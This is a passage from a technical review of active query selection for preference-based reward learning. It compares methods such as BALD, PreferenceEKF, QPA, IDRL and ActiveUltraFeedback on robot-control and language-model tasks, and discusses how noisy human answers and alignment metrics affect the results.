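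Large batches could still be limiting active selection, because smaller ones might have given it a bigger lead. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, which changed only when the budget did. The closest test in the benchmark changed how the labels were spread over training, halving or doubling the first batch while keeping the total number of labels fixed. This made little difference in most tasks, but it also changed when the labels arrived.

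Redundancy may be less common on this robot. The gridworld has 16 cells, so a pool of clips from it contains many near-copies. A four-legged robot has many joints that move continuously, so two random pairs of clips are rarely alike. If so, the harm from large batches depends on the environment.

Disagreement followed by coverage closely resembles Biyik and Sadigh's approach, so its poor result is evidence that their remedy does not carry over, although the similarity measure may have caused that result. Lee and colleagues joined the robot's states in both clips into one list of numbers and measured the distance between lists. Two clips of the same gait, half a stride apart, would count as very different, although they earn about the same reward. BatchBALD avoids this problem because it compares predicted answers instead of states, but it was not among the six rules tested.

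### More ties and better results

With the Equal annotator, disagreement and entropy selected more ties than the other rules, yet the robots still walked better. Variation ratios ranks pairs the same way entropy does, but in the lava gridworld it did badly and probably wasted labels on ties.

Ties on Quadruped carry more information than ties in the lava grid. Most ties in the lava grid were between clips that earned nothing, and the reward model could soon predict them. On Quadruped, a tie means that two different movements earned nearly the same reward, which can rule out more reward functions than learning which clip was better. Learning that clip A earned within 2.5 points of clip B sets both an upper and a lower limit on the difference between their rewards, while learning that A beat B sets only a lower limit.

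The results for the different annotators support this explanation. On Quadruped, labels from Equal and Skip were more useful than Oracle's, although Oracle's are always correct. Oracle must label one clip as better even when the two are almost equal, and training then pushes their predicted rewards apart, whereas a tie label keeps them close.

### Is disagreement the best rule?

Later papers disagree about how well these rules work. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) states that disagreement sampling "reliably resulted in highest performing policies", and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) repeats the statement. But *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and colleagues, 2023)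 says that such rules often beat random selection only marginally.

The more cautious view fits the evidence better. The statement about disagreement is one sentence explaining a choice of method, and both papers used disagreement in every experiment, so neither compares it with another rule. The benchmark's comparison covers only Quadruped, the only one of three robots on which active selection did better in the PEBBLE experiments. The later result therefore confirms the earlier one but doesn't show that active selection helps on other tasks.

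Metcalf and colleagues improved performance without changing the selection rule by also training the reward model to predict the robot's next state. This training used all the stored behaviour and needed no extra labels. With 50 labels on Quadruped, the agent reached 83% of the performance it would get from the true reward, compared with 38% without this training. On Walker, it reached 66% instead of 21%.

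### Is retraining from scratch necessary?

Clarke also suspected that continuous training uses early labels too often. Lee and colleagues initialized the networks once and kept training them as labels arrived. If labels arrive in ten equal batches and training makes one pass through all the labels after each batch, a label from the first batch is used ten times and a label from the last is used once. If training instead uses a fixed number of randomly drawn labels after each batch, a label from the first batch is used about 29 times as often, on average, as one from the last.

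Active selection still won on Quadruped, so continuous training does not always make it fail. But the benchmark has no runs with retraining, which might have improved the results. Continuous training could even help active selection by accident. If it leaves the ensemble too uncertain about recent clips, the system will select clips of the agent's current behaviour more often, and those labels tend to be the most useful.

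Other reward models can give old and new labels their proper weight without retraining. Zhou and Biyik built one, PreferenceEKF, that uses each label once and then never returns to it. The method works as follows:

1. It trains a network on a few labels and records how the weights change.
2. It finds the 200 main directions of change, and from then on adjusts the network only along those directions.
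3. It keeps a best estimate of the position along each direction, together with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is.
4. After each label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates both.

A new label changes the estimate a lot when uncertainty is high and only slightly when earlier labels have already reduced it. This prevents the newest label from overriding the others. Sampling from the estimate provides as many reward models as the acquisition function needs. When Zhou and Biyik limited several ordinary methods to a similar amount of computation per label, those methods failed to learn the preferences.

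The problem disappears when the reward model is just a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. With a standard penalty on large weights, the training loss has only one minimum, so training to convergence finds the same weights from any starting point, and retraining from scratch makes no difference. Clarke's explanation therefore applies to neural networks that are updated repeatedly, and these experiments don't test it on a large one.

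### The choice of uncertainty estimate

Zhou and Biyik tested the two remaining possible causes of failure, the acquisition function and the uncertainty estimate, on 12 tasks that included running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. The system started with eight labels and then picked 60 queries one at a time from a pool of 150,000 pairs, so redundant batches could not affect the results. A program answered the queries and got about 5–15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik ran each method 12 times and measured how well the reward model predicted new answers during training.

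The table shows how much BALD improved this measure compared with random selection. A p-value near zero means the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Uncertainty estimate | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling, which draws many plausible versions of the final layer | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
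| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Clarke found no significant benefit from BALD in CartPole with either an ensemble or dropout. That result carried over for dropout, which gained nothing, but not for the ensemble, which gained the most. Replacing an ensemble with a different uncertainty estimate is therefore not a reliable remedy.

PreferenceEKF predicted the answers best overall, but active selection raised its score by only 0.01. With active selection, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so with random queries it would still score about 0.04 higher than the actively queried ensemble. In these tasks, a better way of learning from labels improved predictions more than a better choice of queries.

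The acquisition function also mattered. When ensemble disagreement or entropy replaced BALD, the two best-fitting methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling, did no better than random selection. Entropy performed worst of the three functions, although it had been one of the two best acquisition functions on Quadruped. Noise may explain this, since Zhou and Biyik used a noisy annotator and entropy does not separate noise in the answers from what the reward model has yet to learn. In the Quadruped benchmark, four of the six annotators never give random answers, so an uncertain prediction more often means that the reward model has something to learn.

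Small ensembles may also estimate uncertainty too crudely. In a separate test with three runs per size, Zhou and Biyik varied the number of networks. An ensemble of five gave the correct answer a typical probability of 60%, and ensembles of 100 or 150 gave it about 70%. The larger ensembles still fell short of PreferenceEKF, which reached 80% with only five sampled models.

Ensemble disagreement is also an unreliable guide to exploration. Metcalf and colleagues tested RUNE, which adds a bonus where three reward models disagree, on five tasks with two label budgets each. The average score was 0.46 both with and without the bonus. The bonus raised the score from 0.56 to 1.10 on Quadruped with 500 labels, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.45 on the button task with 10,000 labels. The standard deviations were around 0.2, so the loss is less certain than the gain.

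### Uncertainty in large reward models

A language model with billions of parameters is too expensive to train five times, let alone 100. Researchers therefore usually keep one pretrained model frozen and train only small parts on top of it. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in language reward models:

- an ensemble of small networks, called heads, that all read the frozen model's features
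- an ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra weights that change the language model itself
- dropout just before the final layer of a model trained with DPO
- a single weighted sum of the frozen features, with a formula for its uncertainty

Heads that share the same features and labels can easily end up too alike. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* therefore has a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. A second penalty keeps predicted rewards centred on zero. Without it, one head could give two responses rewards of 1 and 0 while another gave them 11 and 10. Both heads would prefer the first response with 73% probability, but their rewards for it would differ by 10, which would look like high uncertainty.

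Melikidze and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which represents many possible reward functions instead of one, to select language-model preference data. This method is closer to head ensembles than its name suggests, since *RewardUQ* gives three of the earlier studies they cite for it as examples of head ensembles.

No method was consistently best in experiments using models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that relied on frozen features did much better when the language model had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose language model, they did worse than adapters or dropout, which can change the features. The reward models used as starting points had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so a team with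 a new kind of task may not have one.

Calibration was reasonably good. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by less than 0.1 on average. The error in the upper and lower limits on those probabilities was below 0.01, but this is a weak test because it penalises a range only when the true frequency falls outside it. A range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a selection rule.

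*RewardUQ* also ranks the methods by whether they are confident at the right times. A prediction counts as confident if the reward ranges of the two responses do not overlap. The score is

score = C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and C_T and C_F are the numbers of confident ones among them. Suppose a model gets 80 predictions right and 20 wrong. If it is confident in 40 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, it scores 0.37. If it is confident in 40 and 10, its confidence says nothing about whether it is right, but it still scores 0.20 because the formula also rewards accuracy. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a more useful uncertainty estimate.

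These measurements also come from reward models trained on tens of thousands of labels, whereas active selection has to rank queries when labels are still scarce. Gleave and Irving had already found that an ensemble can be well calibrated on average while its disagreement is only weakly related to which predictions are wrong. *RewardUQ* does not use any of its estimates to choose queries, so it cannot show whether better calibration would help active selection beat random selection. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments on small networks, better calibration did not seem to help. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods but gained almost nothing from choosing its queries, though they measured calibration on only one task with three runs.

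## Do more informative queries produce better behaviour?

Zhou and Biyik judged selection rules by how well the reward model predicted new answers. But a reward model is meant to train an agent that behaves well, and it can become more accurate overall without helping the agent. Clarke's seven hypotheses do not cover this failure, because they explain why active selection might not find informative queries. Here the queries are informative, but about things that do not affect what the agent does.

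### Queries about places the agent no longer goes

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in a toy navigation task. An agent started at (1, 1) on a flat surface and had to reach (10, 10) as fast as it could, moving at most one unit along each axis per step. It trained with PEBBLE, the method that has an agent explore before the first query, and received only eight labels. For each label, a program compared two five-step clips and preferred the one that stayed closer to the goal.

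The first query was random in every run. After that, random selection and ensemble disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current policy did not visit. The agent learned much faster under a third rule, which took clips only from its most recent behaviour.

The cause is that PEBBLE's queries can include old behaviour. PEBBLE keeps this behaviour in a replay buffer because it trains off-policy, which means that it goes on learning from past experience. Suppose the agent now heads roughly towards the goal, but the buffer still holds clips of it wandering around the bottom right corner. No label covers that corner, so the reward models' predictions differ there and active selection picks those clips for labelling. The new labels make the reward model more accurate in that corner, but the agent has no reason to go back. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

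They also give an error bound to show why accuracy matters most where the agent goes:

average error in value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits in the long run, γ is the discount factor, and α is the error in the agent's own estimate of long-term reward. With γ at 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can add up to a value error of 1. The bound does not include errors in states and actions the policy never visits. But it only concerns how well the agent can judge its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it rarely takes, so the reward model must be accurate a little beyond the current behaviour.

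### From a flat surface to walking robots

Hu and colleagues then tested this diagnosis on simulated robots. They used six walking, running and standing tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) and three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Their method, QPA, changes PEBBLE in three ways:

- It picks queries at random from the latest 10 episodes in most tasks, whereas PEBBLE uses ensemble disagreement to pick them from the latest 100.
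- It takes half of the agent's training experience from those recent episodes.
- It cuts 20 shorter pairs of clips out of every labelled pair, to get more use from each label.

The table gives the average result over five runs, as a return for the DMControl tasks and a success rate for the robot arm. A program answered the queries.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on the true reward |
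|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

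QPA also came first at every other label budget that Hu and colleagues tabulated, winning all 15 comparisons, but the size of the gain varies a lot. On the Walker walking task, the return doubled, with standard deviations of about 130 to 160 points. On the three robot-arm tasks, the gains were 5 to 7 percentage points and most standard deviations were around 40, so those results alone would show very little.

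The table shows the combined effect of all three changes. To separate them, Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on both Walker tasks and Cheetah, changing only where the queries came from. The clips PEBBLE normally queried were very unlikely under the current policy. Restricting the queries to recent episodes made the clips much more likely and raised performance considerably. This is good evidence that both the cause and the remedy transferred from the flat surface to these three tasks.

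Another experiment on the locomotion tasks made the reverse change. It drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer and kept the rest of the method the same, and performance fell. Hu and colleagues conclude that searching old behaviour for something useful wastes labels, because it finds good behaviour only by chance.

That conclusion may not hold when informative behaviour is rare. In these tasks, almost any two recent clips differ in quality. But in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may have scored once by luck a long time ago, and that clip could be more informative than anything in the latest 10 episodes. The two failures therefore need opposite remedies, a wider pool of clips for rare behaviour and a narrower one for misalignment.

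Even in the locomotion tasks, cutting the pool from 10 episodes to 5 did not reliably help, perhaps because clips from so few episodes are too alike. For the robot arm, Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60 episodes instead of 10.

QPA picks its queries at random and uses a single reward model, so its success is not evidence for active selection. The results show random selection from a good pool, the recent episodes, beating ensemble disagreement on a worse one. Hu and colleagues did not test whether disagreement would beat random selection within that good pool, so their results don't show whether active selection is worthwhile once the pool is improved.

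Misalignment is also an unlikely cause of the failure that Clarke set out to explain, because Christiano and colleagues trained their agents on-policy, and Hu and colleagues note that on-policy methods do not have this problem. Misalignment is a more plausible explanation for the results of Clarke's own experiments, where each pool included clumsy behaviour from early in an agent's training.

Another result supports the idea that overall accuracy is the wrong goal. When labels kept arriving throughout training, agents trained with QPA often learned faster than agents trained on the true reward, and on the Quadruped running task they also reached a higher score. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from the agent's current behaviour can include information about long-term consequences, which an agent given a step-by-step reward has to work out for itself.

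### Asking only what could change the best policy

Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that reinforcement learning needs a good policy, not a close approximation of the true reward, so ordinary active learning methods have the wrong objective. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) had already built this idea into an acquisition function, IDRL, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*.

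IDRL starts by sampling several reward functions that fit the labels so far and training a policy for each. Any of these candidate policies might be the best one. It then chooses a query in two steps:

(π₁, π₂) = the two candidates that maximise H[Ĝ(π) − Ĝ(π′) | D]

q\* = the query that maximises I[Ĝ(π₁) − Ĝ(π₂) ; answer to q | D]

Here Ĝ(π) is the current belief about a policy's return, D is the set of labels, H is entropy and I is mutual information. The first step finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. The second finds the query that reveals most about that difference.

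Suppose a robot is collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Of the two promising routes, one passes a cherry and an apple, and the other passes the same cherry and some corn. Neither reaches the pear. The robot's uncertainty about each food, measured as a variance, is 4 for the cherry and the pear and 1 for the apple and the corn. If the robot chooses queries to learn the most about the reward, it asks about the cherry or the pear first. But the difference in reward between the two routes depends only on the apple and the corn. Its variance is 2, and learning about the cherry doesn't reduce it. An exact rating of the apple cuts it to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then cuts it to 0. With IDRL, the robot therefore needs only these two queries, whereas learning the whole reward takes four.

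Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each query asked for a rating of one clip instead of a comparison. The table shows regret after 20 queries, averaged over 30 runs. Regret is how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best.

| Selection rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
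| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Every rule chose among clips from the same fixed policy, which wandered along the whole corridor, so the rules differed only in which clips they picked. Choosing clips for information about the reward did slightly worse than choosing at random. IDRL did far better than both, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL first queried clips near the robot's starting position, then clips further along the corridor as the robot learned to travel, while the other rules spread their queries over the whole corridor.

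IDRL's advantage was much less consistent when Lindner and colleagues moved to neural-network reward models and eight standard robotics tasks, with 1,400 comparisons per run and five runs per task. IDRL learned faster on average, but it did worse than random selection on HalfCheetah and about the same on Walker2d. Its pool of clips was also wider, because it included clips of its candidate policies. Leaving those out usually made IDRL worse, but improved it on one task.

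The task may explain part of the difference. In standard running tasks, the reward depends mostly on speed, and speed is rewarded equally everywhere, so nearly every clip is useful for training the reward model. In the corridor, the robot has to learn where to stop, and most clips provide no information about that. If this is right, IDRL should help most when the policy depends on a small part of the reward function.

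IDRL also takes a lot of computation. In the corridor it ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other rules. Training the candidate policies only once, at the start, cut the running time to 20 hours for the swimming robot but raised the regret to 7.6, which was still lower than with random selection.

### Choosing in advance what matters

IDRL looks for the best policy in one environment, so its reward model may generalise poorly to another. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define what matters. The designer supplies a function f(R, R′) that is high when two reward functions agree in the ways that count. The best query is then the one after which the remaining plausible reward functions agree most:

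score(Q) = Σ_q E_{w,w′}[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(R_w, R_w′)] / E_w[P(q | Q, w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are the parameters of two reward functions drawn from the current belief. The product P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) gives more weight to pairs in which both reward functions predicted the answer, because those pairs remain plausible after the answer is observed.

In the walking robot example, the four reward models disagree about speed and smoothness. BALD scores the speed query at 0.49 nats and the smoothness query at 0.37, so it selects the speed query. If the robot will work on a treadmill that fixes its speed, the designer can set f to 0 when two reward functions agree about smoothness and −1 when they disagree. The speed query then scores −0.5, the same as making no query, and the smoothness query scores −0.18, so the new rule selects the smoothness query.

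Ellis and colleagues show that BALD's objective, mutual information, is the special case of this formula in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of the parameters. An ordinary information-seeking rule therefore treats every parameter as equally important, including those that never affect a decision.

Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers, another uses a standard measure of the distance between them, and the third checks whether they rank a set of behaviours alike. In each experiment, the system learned a reward in one setting and had to apply it in another. In the first, 10 of the 15 features of the behaviour changed distribution. In the second, the system learned where to hold a spoon with one make of robot arm and had to apply this to another. In the third, it learned a preference for writing quality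 from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new rules beat mutual information in all three experiments, with 50 or 100 runs each.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments compared the new rules only with mutual information, which did worse than random selection in the corridor. They therefore do not show that the new rules beat random selection. Ellis and colleagues measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one in the chosen respects, but they did not train an agent on it, so they did not test whether behaviour improves. Their reward functions had few parameters, and they leave neural networks to future work.

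### Uncertain pairs make poor training data

A similar split between good reward models and good behaviour appears in language models. Melikidze and colleagues built ActiveUltraFeedback to compare selection rules on about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 openly available models from 12 families wrote a response, and a selection rule picked two. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model, predicted the quality of each response and estimated the uncertainty of each prediction. The ensemble learned from the new labels after every 64 prompts.

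Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. They tested the language model on mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general response quality.

The rules they compared include these:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB look for the best response and compare it with a strong rival.
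- Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random plausible quality for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and takes the actual best and worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the same large model with the same small one and assumes, without asking, that the large one wins.

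InfoMax and DeltaUCB can choose different pairs of responses to compare. Suppose response A has a predicted quality of 2 ± 0.2 and response B of −2 ± 0.2, while C and D both have 0 ± 1.5. The probability that A beats B is then between 0.97 and 0.99, and the probability that C beats D is between 0.05 and 0.95. InfoMax picks C and D because the result of comparing them is the most uncertain. DeltaUCB picks A and B because their gap in quality could be the largest.

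The table shows what each rule picked and how much the trained models improved over the starting model. Differences of at least 0.008 after DPO, or 0.02 for a reward model, count as significant.

| Rule | Average score of the better response | Average score of the worse response | Gain after DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
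| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax produced about as good a reward model as random selection did, but a clearly worse language model. It mostly picked responses from small, old models, because their quality is erratic and so hard to predict. Even the winners in its pairs averaged 3.67, below the 4.04 of a typical random response. A reward model can learn a lot about where quality begins to fail from comparing two mediocre responses. But DPO trains a language model to favour the winner over the loser, which here meant favouring one mediocre response over another.

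High-quality responses alone were not enough to produce a large gain either. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent winners, but their losers were almost as good, and their gains after DPO were about as small as InfoMax's. All four rules with an average gap between winner and loser above 1.5 points produced gains of at least 0.111, and all four with a gap below 1 point produced gains of 0.046 or less.

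These results show that the best pairs for training a reward model are not the best pairs for DPO. This failure differs somewhat from query-policy misalignment. Nobody trained a language model on InfoMax's reward model, so the results do not show that it would have produced bad behaviour.

DRTS also needed less data. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, it produced better language models than random selection, DTS or MaxMinLCB did with 60,000. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results from the original dataset.

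The benefit of DRTS seems to come mainly from which two responses enter the training data, and much less from the judge's label. When one response scores 4.75 and the other 1.97, the judge's answer is usually easy to predict, so the query is nearly worthless by BALD's standard. DeltaQwen uses no judge and gained slightly more than DRTS with DPO.

The downstream gain from DRTS is fairly robust. DRTS beat random selection on all four sets of prompts that Melikidze and colleagues tried, whereas InfoMax did worse than random selection on every set. The general-quality benchmark accounts for most of the average gain, but without it DRTS still gains 0.083, against 0.036 for random selection. Over five repeat runs, the average gain after DPO was 0.114, a little below the figure in the table. But the reward models trained with DRTS gained 0.277 on average over the same runs, no better than the 0.278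 for random selection.

The advantage also depends on using DPO. With IPO, another way of training on preferences, DRTS gained 0.158 and random selection 0.123. With SimPO, a third method, they gained 0.181 and 0.166, a difference equal to the standard deviation between SimPO runs. Random selection needed far more pairs to reach these gains, so DRTS still saves data, but most of its lead on the full dataset disappears.

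### Can the pool explain the opposite results?

The null result for online DPO, where random selection was hard to beat, seems to contradict this. Both studies used a selection rule that favoured large predicted gaps in quality. The clearest difference between them is the source of the candidate responses. Oh and colleagues took all of theirs from the model they were training, while Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters.

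A rule that looks for large gaps can only find them if the responses vary in quality. Suppose the quality of the responses to a prompt follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two random responses then differ by 1.13σ on average, and the best and worst of 30 differ by 4.09σ, so

largest possible gain in gap = (4.09 − 1.13)σ ≈ 3σ

Under this simple model, the average gap for MaxMin pairs is 3.6 times the gap for random pairs. In ActiveUltraFeedback the average gaps were 3.32 and 0.96, a ratio of 3.5, so the model fits well. If responses from a single language model vary a tenth as much, the gain from perfect selection is also a tenth as large. The variation between responses is a property of the environment, like the share of informative clips in a gridworld, and it limits what any selection rule of this kind can achieve.

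Melikidze and colleagues tested the effect of the pool directly by running DRTS on smaller sets of models.

| Pool | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | 0.112 |
| 15 largest (27 to 671 billion parameters) | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest (0.5 to 23 billion parameters) | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

Removing the smaller half of the models cut the gain by 85%, to less than random selection gained from the full pool. The remaining large models all write good responses to these prompts, so DRTS had no bad ones to pair them with. Ten models from the two extremes of size did better than either half of 15, so the contrast between candidates mattered more than their number.

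This makes pool diversity a strong candidate for why the two studies disagree. A single model's responses to one prompt probably vary even less than those of 15 large models from different developers. But the experiment has no result for random selection on the smaller pools. Random selection might also have gained almost nothing from the 15 largest models, in which case DRTS could have kept a lead. The experiment shows that a uniform pool makes poor training data, but it only suggests that such a pool removes the advantage of active selection.

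Several other differences could have contributed:

- **The model that predicts the gaps.** Oh and colleagues used the reward implied by the model in training, which starts with no information about quality. Melikidze and colleagues started from a strong reward model, so their predictions were useful early on. The labels that trained that reward model do not count towards the total.
- **What the rule selects.** Oh and colleagues' rule first chose among prompts and then among pairs. ActiveUltraFeedback used every prompt and chose only the pair.
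- **Whose responses the model learns from.** In ActiveUltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter model could learn from the responses of much larger ones. In online DPO, it could learn only from its own. This cannot be the whole story, because DTS picked the best responses available and still gained very little.
- **How the studies measured success.** Oh and colleagues mainly used win rates, as scored by the judge that had labelled the training pairs. Melikidze and colleagues used separate benchmarks.

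The first of these is the hardest to separate from the pool. A method could find only small gaps because its predictor is weak or because the pool is too uniform to contain large ones. Running DRTS and random selection on responses from one model, with the same strong reward model making the predictions, would show how much of the difference is due to the pool.

Differences in the starting pools may explain why Hu and colleagues did better with a narrower pool for robots, while Melikidze and colleagues did better with a wider one for language models. PEBBLE's pool was varied but not relevant enough to what the agent was doing. A language model's own responses are relevant by definition but may be too similar to teach it much. Widening the pool also takes more compute, because ActiveUltraFeedback needs 30 responses to each prompt to produce one labelled pair. Generating them took about 600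 GPU hours, compared with 32 for selecting the pairs and updating the ensemble. The extra compute is worthwhile when labels come from human experts, but not when a cheap automatic judge provides them.

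## What changes with human answers and misspecified rewards?

Most of the experiments so far used a program that reads the true reward as the annotator, and assumed that the reward model could represent that reward. Either simplification can hide a failure of active selection. The program answers close calls as reliably as easy ones, which people cannot do. A reward model that cannot represent the true reward can converge on a wrong explanation of the answers, however well the system chooses its queries.

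The same assumptions can also create failures. In the lava gridworld, for example, the labelling program marked most pairs as ties, although a person could probably have told many of them apart.

### Close calls

Active selection often favours pairs whose outcome the reward model cannot predict. A pair can be hard to predict because the reward model needs more training on such pairs or because the two clips are about equally good. People's answers are least reliable when the clips are about equally good. In an experiment described in *CLARIFY* (2025), people compared pairs of robot clips whose true rewards differed by varying amounts. When the difference was larger, people more often had a clear preference, and more of their answers were correct.

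A rough calculation shows how much this can cost. If an annotator gives the wrong answer with probability ε, a label conveys at most

1 − h₂(ε) bits

where h₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, measured in bits. That is 0.53 bits when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.12 bits when 30% are. Suppose people get 10% of random pairs wrong and 30% of actively selected ones. The selected pairs would then have to be about 4.5 times as informative as random ones, before counting errors, just to break even. If people made errors equally often on all pairs, both selection rules would lose about the same share of information and their ranking would change little. Active selection suffers most when errors concentrate on the pairs it picks.

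### Volume removal and easy questions

In robotics, a popular way to choose queries was volume removal. The system keeps a belief over many possible reward functions. When an answer arrives, it multiplies the weight of each function by the probability that the function gave to that answer, so functions that predicted the answer badly lose most of their weight. The best query is the one expected to remove the most weight in total. If p̄ is the average predicted probability that clip A wins, the expected amount removed is

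1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

For pairs of clips, the volume removal score depends only on how close p̄ is to 0.5, so it ranks queries the same way as maximum entropy and variation ratios. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that the best query under this rule is two identical clips. Every reward function gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred, so the query gets the maximum score even though the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually gets stuck on one with a lower score.

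In their example, a robot learns how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, where the ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The table compares three queries, on the assumption that the person's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Speeds compared (m/s) | Volume removed | Information gain (nats) |
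|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

All three queries have an average predicted probability of 0.5, so volume removal scores them equally. But a person choosing between speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 picks the better one at most 55% of the time.

As a remedy, Bıyık and colleagues propose information gain, the same quantity as BALD. They interpret its first term as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and its second as the person's uncertainty when answering. Subtracting the second from the first favours queries whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. They also subtract a penalty from each query's information gain, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the robot should stop once no remaining query's information gain outweighs its penalty.

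Another of their changes lets people answer "about equal". With the setting used in the experiments, two equally good clips get that answer 46% of the time, and clips 3 units apart 10%. This option stops identical clips from being the best query under volume removal, and it reduced the number of wrong answers.

In simulations with 100 users, information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, but only slightly fewer than with random queries. This suggests that information gain's queries were easier than volume removal's mostly because they avoided a problem that volume removal had introduced.

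Bıyık and colleagues then tested both methods on people. Fifteen worked with a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each query. People rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour resulting from information gain.

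This is good evidence that BALD suits people better than volume removal does. However, the user study did not compare BALD with random queries, so it does not show that people would have taught the robot faster with BALD.

### Does success with simulated users mean better behaviour?

*Asking Easy Questions* measured success in its simulations by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned reward weights and the true ones. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows that this measure can be misleading. It used only simulated users, whose true weights are known, and examined what can be inferred about a robot's behaviour from good scores on such users.

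In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a user gives short paths and smooth paths a weight of 0.5 each. One estimate of these weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and another is 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. On one navigation task, the robot loses 0.08 units of reward by following the first estimate and 0.52 by following the second. On a similar task with a different destination, it loses 0.17 with the first and nothing with the second. They prove that for any alignment below 1, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

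The problem was also common in randomly generated navigation, driving and drink-serving tasks, where the correlation between alignment and the reward collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45 and was negative for some users. Measuring the reward directly avoids this problem, but a good result in one environment may not carry over to the next. The correlation between rewards in training and test environments averaged 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving, though it was 0.80 for serving drinks.

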